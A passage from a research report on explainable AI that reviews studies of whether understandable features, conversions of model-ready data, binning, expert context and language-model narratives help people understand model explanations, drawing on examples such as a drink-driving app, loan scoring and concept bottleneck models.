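| Units, weight and duration: new cases against practice cases | No significant change |
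| New cases: gender against weight | 0.96 |
| New cases: gender against duration | 0.96 |
| New cases: gender against units | 0.78 |
| New cases: stomach fullness against weight | 0.44 |
| New cases: stomach fullness against duration | 0.44 |

The advantage of stomach fullness over units wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. During practice, only gender stood out, and stomach fullness had no advantage over the numerical features. The pattern didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so it seems to reflect how people learn from features in general, with or without explanations. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), Warren's doctoral thesis, includes two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people, and again concludes that categorical features are easier to understand.

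How the researchers chose the cases may explain part of the difference. For a gender case, they looked for a person whose result would flip if their gender changed. The formula gives a woman a higher alcohol level than an otherwise identical man, so every such case must be a woman over the limit or a man under it. Anyone who spotted this could get all eight gender cases right without looking at the other features. The stomach cases presumably work the same way, with an empty stomach meaning "over". No rule that simple works for weight, because someone who weighs 70 kg could be on either side of the limit.

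Warren and colleagues offer another explanation, that accuracy fell as the number of different values rose. In the cases they used, gender had two values, weight had 36 and duration had 60. If this is right, a lender could make income easier to learn from by dividing it into a few bands, though this would lose some detail.

Either way, the experiment shows that understanding a feature isn't enough to understand its role in a decision. Everyone knows what body weight is, and participants had 40 practice cases with the correct answers, but they didn't get better at using weight.

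### The same numbers under unfamiliar names

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, come closer to isolating the effect of the features themselves. They took cases from the drink-driving app and gave the features new names:

| Drink-driving app | Chemical-safety app |
|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | Occupational exposure limit (ppm) |
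| Alcohol (units) | pH (units) |
| Duration of drinking (minutes) | Exposure duration (minutes) |
| Gender (male or female) | Air pollution rating (e-01 or e-00) |
| Stomach (empty or full) | PNEC rating (EC10 or EC50) |

The numbers and the logic behind the decisions stayed the same, but "over the limit" became "not safe". Someone who used only the figures would therefore do equally well with both apps.

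In the main experiment, 177 people studied 16 decisions with explanations and then predicted 16 new ones. People given the familiar names got 66% right, compared with 56% for those given the unfamiliar ones and 50% expected from guessing. Familiarity accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy (partial η² = 0.14).

Another 173 people decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's 63% of the time with familiar names and 57% with unfamiliar ones (partial η² = 0.06).

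These results are good evidence that features can limit understanding even when the calculation stays the same. But they don't show how much the explanations contributed. People already know that drinking more raises the alcohol level and that eating first lowers it, so they could predict many of SafeLimit's answers without learning anything from the explanations. Every group received explanations, so there is no comparison with people who had only prior knowledge.

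The relabelling was also extreme. The chemical app's rules came from alcohol and were unrelated to real chemistry, so even a chemist might have struggled. An external risk estimate is obscure to a loan applicant, but it is at least related to borrowing.

Celar and Byrne then reversed all the app's decisions, so that it said "under the limit" when the person was over it. According to their summary of the results, people were now *less* accurate with the familiar names and rated the explanations as less helpful. Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with the app. People who know about alcohol were presumably unwilling to predict that a heavy drinker would be fit to drive, while people who saw "PNEC rating" had no reason to object.

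This kind of disagreement helps anyone affected by a faulty model. A person who understands the features may be worse at predicting the model's decisions but is more likely to notice that the model is faulty.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Both experiments also asked people what they thought of the explanations, and the answers often didn't match what people had learned. These are the averages for the three groups in Warren and colleagues' study:

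| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanations | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who received counterfactual explanations rated their satisfaction 0.76 standard deviations higher, and their trust 0.88 higher, than people who received causal ones. But they weren't significantly better at predicting the app's answers. The causal group also gave lower ratings than people who received no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

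Celar and Byrne found a similar mismatch in their main experiment, where people judged counterfactual explanations more helpful but learned no more from them. When people made their own decisions, counterfactual explanations improved accuracy slightly, but the difference in judged helpfulness narrowly missed statistical significance.

These comparisons are between types of explanation. Warren and colleagues didn't measure satisfaction separately for categorical and numerical features, so their results don't show which features people liked better. For familiar and unfamiliar names, ratings and accuracy did agree as long as the app was right.

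### Selecting features for understandability

Rossberg and colleagues ran the most direct test of easier features. They built models with and without these features, using the telecoms and medical datasets for which they had collected ratings, and compared the resulting explanations.

They published a trial version in April 2026. Rossberg and colleagues shortlisted the ten most informative features, kept the five that people had rated most understandable, and trained a model on those. For comparison, they trained another model on the five most informative features, regardless of the ratings. They measured balanced accuracy, which for the medical data is

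$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(\text{share of smokers identified}+\text{share of non-smokers identified})$$

A model that guesses, or calls everyone a smoker, scores 50%. The results for two types of model were:

| Dataset and model | Five most informative features | Five understandable features |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| Telecoms, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
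| Medical, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| Medical, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |

Among the models tested, using easier features lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points, and one model improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single split of the data into training and test cases, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The April version didn't include a test with users, and its explanations had an obvious fault. The researchers had encoded each type of contract as a separate true-or-false column and let the algorithm choose among the columns. One explanation listed a customer's contract as not month-to-month and not one year, but didn't give the actual type. This used two of the five places for one fact and repeated the wording problem from the child-protection project. An average rating for "contract" couldn't reveal the fault, because people had rated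 the original feature and not the separate columns.

Rossberg and colleagues improved the procedure in October 2026. It now worked as follows:

1. Collect ratings for every feature and average them.
2. Set aside 30% of the cases for testing.
3. Train a random forest on the rest, discard the features it found least useful, and repeat. This ranks the features by how informative they are.
4. Plot their importance and find the "elbow", the point after which it drops off. Keep the features above it, which left nine for telecoms and eight for the medical data.
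5. From that shortlist, keep the five with the highest understandability scores.
6. Train a new random forest on those five features, and tune its settings.

The comparison model again used the five most informative features. These are the features each model ended up with, in order of importance:

| Model | Features | Average understandability | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, informative | Tenure, online backup, online security, tech support, contract | 3.96 | 75.35% |
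| Telecoms, understandable | Internet service, tech support, total charges, monthly charges, contract | 4.16 | 75.25% |
| Medical, informative | Gtp, serum creatinine, height, gender, haemoglobin | 3.54 | 75.40% |
| Medical, understandable | Height, age, gender, haemoglobin, weight | 3.79 | 75.54% |

Choosing understandable features lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on the telecoms data and raised it by slightly more than that on the medical data. Both differences are negligible because they are smaller than the variation from dividing the data differently. When the researchers trained a forest on all the features for each of 50 divisions, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.9 points for the telecoms data and 0.3 points for the medical data.

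Accuracy may have fallen only slightly partly because features overlap. The understandable telecoms model lost "tenure", the number of months someone has been a customer, but gained monthly and total charges. One customer in the study pays 96.05 a month and has paid 1,740.70 in total, which works out at about 18 months. The model could therefore recover most of the information in tenure from the charges.

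The shortlist also limits how bad the result can be, because every feature on it is fairly informative. But it limits the improvement too, because the procedure keeps five of the eight features on the list and so can replace at most three of the top five. It replaced two medical features and three telecoms ones, and the average ratings rose by only 0.25 and 0.20 respectively on a five-point scale.

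### What people made of the explanations

Rossberg and colleagues then used SHAP and a template to write explanations for ten cases from each model. Each explanation stated the prediction, then the features that supported it, then any that counted against it. A typical one stated that a customer would probably leave because of their month-to-month contract, fibre-optic internet, lack of tech support and above-average monthly charges, although their below-average total charges made this less likely.

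The researchers excluded a few responses, which left 59 people who rated explanations one at a time and 60 who chose between pairs. All were members of the public in Ireland, the United Kingdom or the United States.

The raters answered ten questions about each explanation, for a total score between 10 and 50. The explanations with understandable features scored higher by 1.03 points for telecoms (95% confidence interval −0.45 to 2.51) and by 0.08 points for the medical data (−0.80 to 0.97). Neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the sample may have been too small, but the medical interval makes a gain of much more than one point unlikely. Both kinds of explanation scored around 30, the middle of the scale.

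The questionnaire isn't ideal for this purpose because only some of its questions are about understanding. Others are about whether the explanation is interesting and whether it makes people believe the model will be accurate. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally validated the questionnaire.

In the other half of the study, each person saw two explanations of the same case side by side and picked the one they understood better. They did this five times for each dataset:

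| Dataset | Chose understandable features | Chose most informative features | Estimated probability of choosing understandable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 185 | 115 | 64.5% (95% interval 55.3% to 72.8%) |
| Medical | 200 | 100 | 71.6% (59.3% to 81.3%) |

The estimates are slightly higher than the simple shares (61.7% and 66.7%) because they describe a typical participant after allowing for differences between people. The preference is clearly stronger than chance, but most people preferred the informative version for one of the ten telecoms cases and two of the ten medical ones.

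The medical explanations showed the stronger preference but almost no difference in ratings. This can happen because direct comparison is more sensitive than separate ratings. Someone who sees "Gtp" and "weight" side by side will probably notice which one they know, but might give either explanation a middling score if they saw it alone. People also differed widely in how generously they scored. In the medical data, differences between raters accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores that the type of explanation didn't explain.

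The choices show which explanations people *thought* they understood better. No one had to say what haemoglobin was or predict what the model would do with another patient. The SafeLimit experiments showed that people can prefer an explanation without learning more from it.

People may also have preferred reasons that seemed sensible. The understandability score includes questions about whether a feature is important and fair to use, so the algorithm favours features that people approve of. Most people can see why high charges would make a customer leave, but it is less obvious why a lack of online backup would. They might therefore prefer an explanation that mentions charges, even if they understand one that mentions online backup equally well.

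A better test would borrow Celar and Byrne's design. Researchers could show one group explanations with understandable features and another group the alternative, and ask both to predict the model's output for new cases. They could also ask participants what someone should do to change the outcome, which is often what an affected person most wants to know.

### What five features cost

The accuracy figures above compare one set of five features with another. They don't show what it costs to use only five. Rossberg and colleagues also trained forests on all the features to check how much the results varied, and those figures suggest an answer:

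| Dataset | All features | Five most informative | Five understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms (19 features) | 73.3% | 75.35% | 75.25% |
| Medical (24 features) | 83.1% | 75.40% | 75.54% |

Five features seem to be enough for the telecoms data. For the medical data, going from 24 features to five lowers accuracy by almost eight percentage points, far more than any loss from choosing understandable features over informative ones.

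The comparison is rough because the researchers tuned the models with five features, while the models with all the features used default settings. Tuning would probably have improved those too, so the medical gap could be wider and the apparent gain for telecoms might disappear. The figures for all features are also averages over 50 divisions of the data, but the variation between divisions is far too small to explain an eight-point difference.

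A breakdown of the medical errors shows what the loss could mean for patients. The model with five understandable features identified 95% of smokers, compared with 87% for the larger model. However, its balanced accuracy implies that it identified only 56% of non-smokers, compared with 79%. It would wrongly label 44 out of every 100 non-smokers as smokers, and the larger model would do this to 21. (Part of this gap comes from how readily each model predicts "smoker", which developers can adjust, but balanced accuracy counts both kinds of error and the larger model is still well ahead.)

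A short explanation is useful in a leaflet for patients, but few patients would accept twice as many false alarms in exchange for a shorter explanation. A hospital could try seven or ten features before choosing a number. The study doesn't report accuracy for any number of features between five and the full set, so it isn't clear how quickly the loss of accuracy would shrink as features were added.

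In their April paper, Rossberg and colleagues suggest making the compromise explicit by adding a term to what the model minimises in training. In simplified form, this would be

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{difficulty of the features used}$$

When λ is zero, understandability has no effect on the model. Raising λ trades more accuracy for easier features. This would let developers adjust the balance for each use, but someone would still have to choose λ. In April, the telecoms decision tree gained 0.31 points of understandability and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the extra 0.31 helps the people who read the explanations, which nobody has measured.

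### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers have long disagreed about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. As Rossberg and colleagues summarise the debate, some argue that transparent models are too simple to capture complicated patterns. Others reply that this problem is plausible in theory but rare in practice, so developers should use transparent models by default.

Rudin takes the second view, and one of the best-known examples in its favour is the HELOC model she built with Chen and other colleagues for FICO's competition. They call it a two-layer additive risk model.

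The lower layer sorts the features into ten groups, or subscales, each about one aspect of borrowing. One covers late payments, for example, and another covers recent applications for credit. Each group has its own small model, which adds up points for its features and turns the total into a risk between 0 and 1. The upper layer gives each group a weight and combines the ten risks into a final one:

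$$r_k=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sum_{j\in G_k}f_j(x_j)\Bigr),\qquad p=\sigma\Bigl(c+\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_k r_k\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of features in group $k$, and $f_j$ gives the points for feature $j$. These points change in steps at thresholds, such as an average account age of 48 months. The constants $b_k$ and $c$ are starting points, and $w_k$ is the weight of group $k$.

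As an invented example, suppose the points for late payments, including the starting point, add up to 0.85. The risk for that group is then σ(0.85), or about 70%. If the group's weight is 2, it adds 1.4 to the final score. An applicant could look at the ten groups first, see that late payments raised the score most, and then open that group to find out which ones did.

Chen and colleagues report that their model is as accurate as neural networks on the same data. This is good evidence that developers can make the calculation visible without losing accuracy, at least for a modest table of credit records. Grouping the features also offers a way around the medical model's problem, because a reader can start with ten headings while their model keeps all 23 features.

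But it doesn't show that understandable *features* cost nothing, because the model uses the same features as its competitors, including the external risk estimate.

Much of the dispute over transparent models is about how complicated the calculation should be. Even if critics of these models lost that argument, it would still be unclear whether obscure features are worth keeping. Rossberg and colleagues point out in their April paper that dropping features people can't understand may also reduce accuracy if those features best separate the cases.

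Researchers could measure how much accuracy the two-layer model loses on HELOC without the external risk estimate by training it again without that feature. The loss might be small, because the other 22 features also describe the applicant's credit history and probably contain much of the same information. If so, the lender could drop the estimate and give the applicant reasons such as late payments and high balances. If the loss were large, the lender would have to find out what information the estimate adds and whether the lender could record that information directly.

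## How far explanations can be repaired after training

Dropping the external risk estimate would mean training a new model, so a lender that wants to keep its model could try to repair the explanations instead. Developers can do a lot to an explanation before the applicant sees it, though Chander and Srinivasan's argument implies that repairs won't achieve much, because it assumes that an explanation method can't supply meaning that the data lack. Some repairs need only a few numbers from the data preparation, while others need an expert, a language model or thousands of new labels.

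### Undoing the model-ready form

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts explanations from the model's form into one that people can read. In the paper's example, a model predicts the median house price for a block of homes in California. Ordinary explanation software would list features such as "ocean_prox_nearbay (1.00)" and a median income of 1.23. Pyreal gives the median income as $34,231 and places the block near the bay, in San Bruno.

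(The paper gives the unconverted latitude as −122.41 and the longitude as 37.73. These are the wrong way round, since latitudes only run from −90 to 90, but the mistake is easy to miss in bare numbers.)

The software has to convert both the feature's value and its contribution:

| What developers did to the data | Value in the explanation | Contribution in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled a number | Convert it back with the saved constants | Leave it unchanged |
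| Split a category into true-or-false columns | Show the category | Add up the columns' contributions |
| Grouped a number into bands | Show the original number | Use the band's contribution |
| Merged small categories into a broad one | Show the original category | Use the broad category's contribution |
| Left the feature out of the model | Show the original value | Set it to zero |

The rule for split categories is the least obvious. Suppose the invented lender adds housing to its model as three columns, and the refused applicant rents:

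| Column | Weight | Average | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | +0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Rents | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.12 |
| Lives with family | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Housing: rents** | | | | **−0.32** |

Without the merger, the applicant would see "owns home: false" and "rents: true" as two separate reasons. Merging them gives one reason, which now outranks income and debt share, which contributed −0.2 each. The merged total is also correct. Renting lowers the applicant's score by 0.2, while housing raises the average applicant's score by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12, a difference of −0.32.

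Addition works exactly here because the model is linear. Suppose instead that a model subtracts 1 from the score only if someone doesn't own a home, rents, and asks for a large loan. The baseline is a homeowner who asks for a small loan. The penalty appears only when all three columns have changed, so each column gets a Shapley value of −1/3. Adding the two housing columns gives −2/3 for housing and leaves −1/3 for the loan. If housing had been a single feature, housing and the loan would each have received −1/2. The merged figure therefore depends partly on how many columns the developers used for housing.

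Pyreal can avoid some of these problems by running the explanation method on whole categories. This matters for methods that shuffle a feature's values to see how much the predictions change, because shuffling true-or-false columns separately could put a house in two neighbourhoods at once, or in none.

In their paper on interpretable features, Zytek and colleagues list other conversions that help people:

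- *Meaningful bands.* The child-protection staff often thought in terms of developmental stages, such as infant, toddler and teenager. Bands of equal width would cut across these.
- *Broader categories.* The forest dataset records many soil types, each of which belongs to one of eight geological zones. The explanation can show whichever is more useful.
- *Links to raw data.* A surgeon who sees an average pulse can open the full recording.
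- *Flags on filled-in values.* The explanation marks any value that software has estimated.

The last of these can matter a lot. Suppose an applicant leaves the debt share blank and the lender's software fills in the average of 30%. The debt share then contributes −0.04 × (30 − 30) = 0 to the score, so debt appears to have made no difference. If the applicant's real debt share is 20%, reporting it would raise the score by 0.4. A flag would at least show the applicant that the 30% was the lender's estimate.

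Zytek and colleagues tested Pyreal on 94 people, who rated the usefulness of explanations about house prices and students' grades from 1 to 5:

| Group | Converted explanations | Model-ready explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience with data | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More experience with data | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Had worked in real estate (house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The conversion helped people with little experience of data the most, the group it was designed for. Of the 23 people in this group who commented on faults in the model-ready version, 21 had trouble with the features or their rescaled values. One asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" People who saw the converted version made more comments about the model's reasoning, for example that income affected the price too much.

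The study didn't test whether people understood the features correctly, and some clearly didn't. One person from the real-estate industry was unsure why the number of bedrooms was 190. The instructions had explained that each row described a block of houses, but estate agents are used to thinking about one house at a time.

The premise holds despite these conversions, because the meaning always comes from somewhere other than the explanation method. The developers save the constants and write the feature descriptions. The data contain only coordinates, so the name "San Bruno" has to come from a map. The conversions also can't help with a feature that was obscure from the start. For example, undoing the rescaling of an external risk estimate just gives the applicant the original value, 58. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that only careful selection can make features meaningful.

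### Turning amounts into categories

In Warren and colleagues' SafeLimit experiment, people improved at using categories, such as a full or empty stomach, but not at using amounts. So in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, Warren, Smyth and Keane looked for counterfactuals that change a category. They searched seven datasets for ready-made counterfactuals, meaning pairs of real cases that had different outcomes but differed in only a few features. They ignored very small differences in amounts.

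They counted the pairs in which at least one of the differences was a category. This table gives the number of pairs as a percentage of the cases in each dataset:

| Dataset | Categorical features | One difference | Two differences | Three differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 7 of 9 | 16.6% | 73.7% | 94.5% |
| Blood alcohol | 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 27.4% | 96.3% |
| Horse colic | 19 of 26 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
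| German Credit | 13 of 20 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Heart disease | 7 of 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thyroid disease | 22 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit approval | 9 of 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In five of the seven datasets, short counterfactuals almost never involve a category. The paper says "none", but its figures include one pair for horse colic and three for German Credit. Having many categorical features doesn't seem to help, since about 78% of the features are categorical in both the contraceptive and the thyroid data.

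Warren and colleagues therefore find a counterfactual in the usual way and then convert its amounts into categories. They try two methods:

- *Global binning* splits each feature at its median. In the drink-driving data, the median weight is 94 kg, so 90 kg becomes "low" and 100 kg becomes "high".
- *Local direction* compares only the two cases in the counterfactual, and calls the changed value "higher" or "lower".

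Global binning fails when both values fall on the same side of the median. For example, 100 kg and 115 kg both become "high", and the difference disappears. When the researchers required every difference to remain after binning, the method produced a counterfactual for only about 39% of cases. Requiring just one difference to remain raised this to about 80%, but then some amounts stay as they are. Local direction avoids the problem, and its counterfactuals were nearly as close to the original cases as those from existing methods. The researchers didn't test either method on users.

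The refused loan applicant needed an external risk estimate of 68 instead of 58. If the median is 70, global binning labels both values "low", so the counterfactual is lost. Local direction produces "you would have got the loan with a higher external risk estimate", which is easy to read, but an applicant who raised their estimate to 62 would still be refused. The benefit from the SafeLimit experiment may not carry over to this kind of explanation, because the app's formula treated a stomach as either full or empty, whereas "higher" hides a number that the model still uses.

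This remedy needs no outside knowledge, but it adds very little meaning, only a comparison. For example, software can work out from the data that a patient's "Gtp" is higher than that of nine patients in ten. This is more helpful than the bare number, but it doesn't explain what "Gtp" is or whether the patient should worry.

### Adding context from experts

A more direct approach is to ask someone who understands the features to explain them. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, tested this with a website that sets prices for car insurance. It shows each feature on a card, with the amount by which it raised or lowered the price according to SHAP. The researchers added three kinds of context:

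- an introduction to how the system sets prices and how to read the cards
- a note on each card, from an actuary, about how that feature can affect the price of insurance
- a card stating that the model doesn't use gender, although the website asks for it

Eighty people aged 18 to 35, with little knowledge of AI or insurance, advised a fictional customer called Marianne about her price. They judged 22 statements about the explanation as true or false, or said they didn't know. Some also had interactive tools, such as a chart showing what the price would be if a feature had a different value.

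| | With context | Without context | With interactive tools | Without interactive tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 22) | 15.49 | 14.34 | 14.68 | 15.13 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 4.68 | 3.96 | 4.53 | 4.11 |

Context increased the number of correct answers by about one, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). It clearly increased satisfaction. The interactive tools also increased satisfaction, but did not help people answer the questions correctly.

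The result is weaker evidence about features than it seems. The statements covered whether a feature affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the effect would be the same for someone else, but not what the feature meant. Most people also know roughly what a car's value or a driver's age is, so the actuary's notes had little to clarify. Everyone who got context got all three kinds, so it isn't clear how much the notes contributed. A fairer test would use features like those in HELOC and ask people to define them.

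*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik, 2020), a master's thesis, instead explains where the training data came from. Its explanations answer questions in five categories: how people collected the data, whom the data describe, what the dataset is suitable for, its known problems, and general information such as its release date. Anik took the questions from "datasheets", a standard form of documentation for developers, and shortened them for the public.

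Anik showed 27 people these explanations for four imaginary systems, which dealt with bail, university admissions, facial expressions and speech. Two of the explanations revealed obvious problems, such as a small sample or very few women. People trusted those two systems less (a median of 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31 for the others) and thought they were less fair (17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28, compared with 22.5). Some participants noticed problems that affected them personally. One pointed out that an Indian applicant might doubt an admissions model if only 1% of its training data came from Indians.

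Four of the nine participants with machine-learning experience worried that other people wouldn't understand the explanations. None of the other 18 shared this concern, although one found the English a little difficult. The experts may have confused what people know about machine learning with what they can work out from a bar chart.

This kind of explanation helps people judge a system, but it doesn't make any feature clearer. Anik describes it as about the training data "rather than the features", and three of the experts still wanted to know which factors affected the decisions. An applicant could learn that the lender's data came from 50,000 past loans and still not know what an external risk estimate is.

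Both approaches rely on outside knowledge, so neither refutes the premise. They also depend on different people to keep that knowledge. An actuary can explain why a car's value affects the price of insurance, because insurers still know this. But only the people who collected a dataset can say how they did it, and if they didn't write it down, nobody can add it to an explanation ten years later.

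### Having a language model write the explanation

Language models can easily turn a list of feature contributions into a few sentences. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one such system used against money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Fraud analysts first received SHAP charts, which they found slow to read because they had to know how the features were defined. A language model now turns "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Analysts said this helped them form a first impression of a case faster.

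The column name already contains most of the feature's definition in abbreviated form, presumably the money received in the past 7 days compared with the past 180. The language model, or whoever wrote its instructions, only had to spell it out, so the software gave the feature little meaning it didn't already have.

#### Whether readers understand more

Most studies ask people whether they like the prose. In a study by Martens and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), general users found stories about SHAP values more convincing than SHAP alone in 93% of cases, and stories about counterfactuals more convincing than counterfactuals alone in 90%. The study also measured how well users understood the model's reasoning, which tended to improve greatly. This is the best evidence for this remedy, though it doesn't cover whether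 users understood what each feature means.

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, point out that SHAP often lacks context that is meaningful to people without a technical background, and offer software that adds it as generated text. Few studies have tested whether such text improves people's understanding, or even whether people feel they understand more. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison with LIME asked its 56 participants about ease of use and clarity but not about perceived understanding.

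Even well-written narrative explanations may not help people make decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) argues that such narratives mainly give people a reason to trust a model. It also cites a 2021 study in which people decided less accurately with SHAP or LIME explanations than with the raw data alone.

#### Whether the prose is faithful

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, gave GPT-4o, then a leading language model, the name, value and SHAP contribution of each important feature. A second copy of GPT-4o graded the resulting narratives. These are the average grades out of 4, where "fluency" is how well the style matched examples written by the researchers:

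| Examples in the instructions | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One written by hand | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| One by hand and three by GPT-4o | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Without examples, the narratives were accurate but long and stiff. Adding examples improved the style but made the narratives somewhat less accurate. No readers took part, but the grader had matched human judgements of accuracy in 48 of 50 test cases.

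One style of narrative about whether PDF files contained malware scored 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suggest that this was because the narratives used phrases such as "the larger file size", and the grader had no information about typical sizes. The language model that wrote the narratives didn't have this information either. It could report that a file was 74 KB, but "larger" was a guess, so the grader was arguably right to mark the narratives down.

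Two of the sample narratives for this dataset describe files that are smaller than the metadata inside them. One file has 262 KB of metadata and a total size of 74 KB, and the other has 180 KB of metadata and a total size of 7 KB. This is impossible, so the two columns presumably use different units. The mistake is harder to notice in fluent sentences than it would be in a table.

Later studies check faithfulness more systematically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model reads the narrative and extracts each feature's rank, the direction of its effect, and its value. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends back any errors for correction. *NEURON* (2026) reports that a clinical system's narratives covered features responsible for 94% of the total SHAP contributions. The narratives scored 0.79 for helping people make sense of the prediction,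 compared with 0.27 for SHAP alone. They also drew on reference material that the system looked up, so SHAP wasn't their only source of meaning.

*From XAI to Stories* (2026) found that language models accurately reported whatever information they received, whether or not it included feature attributions. The choice of language model accounted for 50% of the variation in one measure of quality, while including the attributions accounted for only 2%. An explanation can therefore score well even if it leaves out the reasons for the decision.

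#### Features without a description

If a feature has no description, a language model has to leave it unexplained or guess what it means. No study seems to have directly tested which it does, but related studies suggest that it is likely to guess.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) counts how often narratives mention protected attributes that developers had left out of training. These attributes have no SHAP values, so any mention of them comes from the language model. The paper also cites earlier work in which language models reversed effects that seemed counterintuitive. In the pneumonia model, for example, asthma lowered the predicted risk. A narrative that said asthma raised the risk would sound more plausible than an accurate one, but it would hide a dangerous fault in the model.

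Language models also rely heavily on feature names. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026), researchers asked language models to pick useful features and sometimes put plausible names on the wrong columns, which could make the choices much worse. Explanations of German Credit could go wrong in the same way, because an incorrect table of codes would lead to fluent sentences about the wrong facts.

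*LLM-Select* (2024) asked language models how they had calculated the importance scores they had given to features. Most described a calculation that made no sense or that they had never carried out. Current models are much more capable, but they could also produce more convincing guesses.

The usual checks wouldn't catch a wrong definition. Suppose a language model receives "external risk estimate, 58, −0.6" and writes: "Your external risk estimate of 58 was the main reason for the refusal. Try to lower it before you reapply." The rank, value and direction of the effect are all correct. But a higher estimate counts in the applicant's favour, so they should try to raise it. The checker needs the data dictionary to find the mistake, and a lender that has one could have given it to the language model from the start.

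Researchers could test this by giving a language model the same explanation with the original column names, with codes such as "x12", and with names swapped between columns. They could then compare its definitions of the columns with the data dictionary and count how often it responds that it doesn't know.

Of the remedies so far, using a language model to explain features comes closest to refuting this report's premise. Language models are trained on a great deal of public knowledge, so they can identify "Gtp" as a liver enzyme and give its normal range even if the dataset includes neither fact. The people who create a dataset therefore don't have to supply all of its meaning. But this knowledge still comes from outside the dataset, and it only covers what someone has made public. A language model can't determine which document Home Credit means by "document 3", or what a particular loan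 officer had in mind when rating an applicant's "character" as 2.

### Images and text

The individual inputs of an image model almost never mean anything to people, unlike at least some of the columns in most tables. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the brightness of one pixel doesn't explain a decision. Language models have a similar problem because they process text as words and fragments of words. If explanations required understandable inputs, none could work for these models.

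One answer is to make the model go through features that people understand. A *concept bottleneck model* does this in two stages:

1. Experts choose a list of concepts. For birds, these might include "hooked beak" and "webbed feet".
2. People label every training photo with the concepts it shows, as well as the species.
3. A neural network learns to estimate the concepts from the pixels.
4. A second model, often a linear one, learns to predict the species from the concepts alone.

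For a photo $x$, the first stage computes the concepts $\hat c=g(x)$ and the second computes the prediction $\hat y=f(\hat c)$. As an invented example, suppose a model that tells hawks from ducks computes

$$\text{score for hawk} = -1 + 3\times\text{hooked beak} - 2\times\text{webbed feet}$$

If the network's estimates are 0.9 for a hooked beak and 0.1 for webbed feet, the score is 1.5, and the probability of a hawk is 82%. A birdwatcher who can see that the beak is flat can change the 0.9 to 0. The score falls to −1.2 and the probability to 23%.

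Anyone can follow the second stage, but the first is still a neural network, and nobody can easily tell why it estimated 0.9 for the beak. A concept is like the external risk estimate in this way, since both are scores from another model. Unlike the risk estimate, though, a person can check the concept by looking at the beak in the photo.

Other methods leave the original model alone and look for concepts afterwards. They run the trained model on a separate "probe" dataset, in which people have labelled the concepts, and record which concepts go with which predictions. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed how much this depends on the probe dataset. They explained the same model, which recognises 365 types of scene, with two different ones:

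| Predicted scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | Tree, hedge, land, path, pole | Tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Only the vocabulary and photos used to explain the model had changed. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photos but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, which may be why the explanation for the cornfield included a dog. The researchers also used both datasets to label 123 units inside the network, and 60 of them got very different labels. One was labeled a "pool table" detector using ADE20k and a "horse" detector using Pascal. These results apply to explanations added after training. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't compare probe datasets for concept bottleneck models, whose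 concepts developers fix before training.

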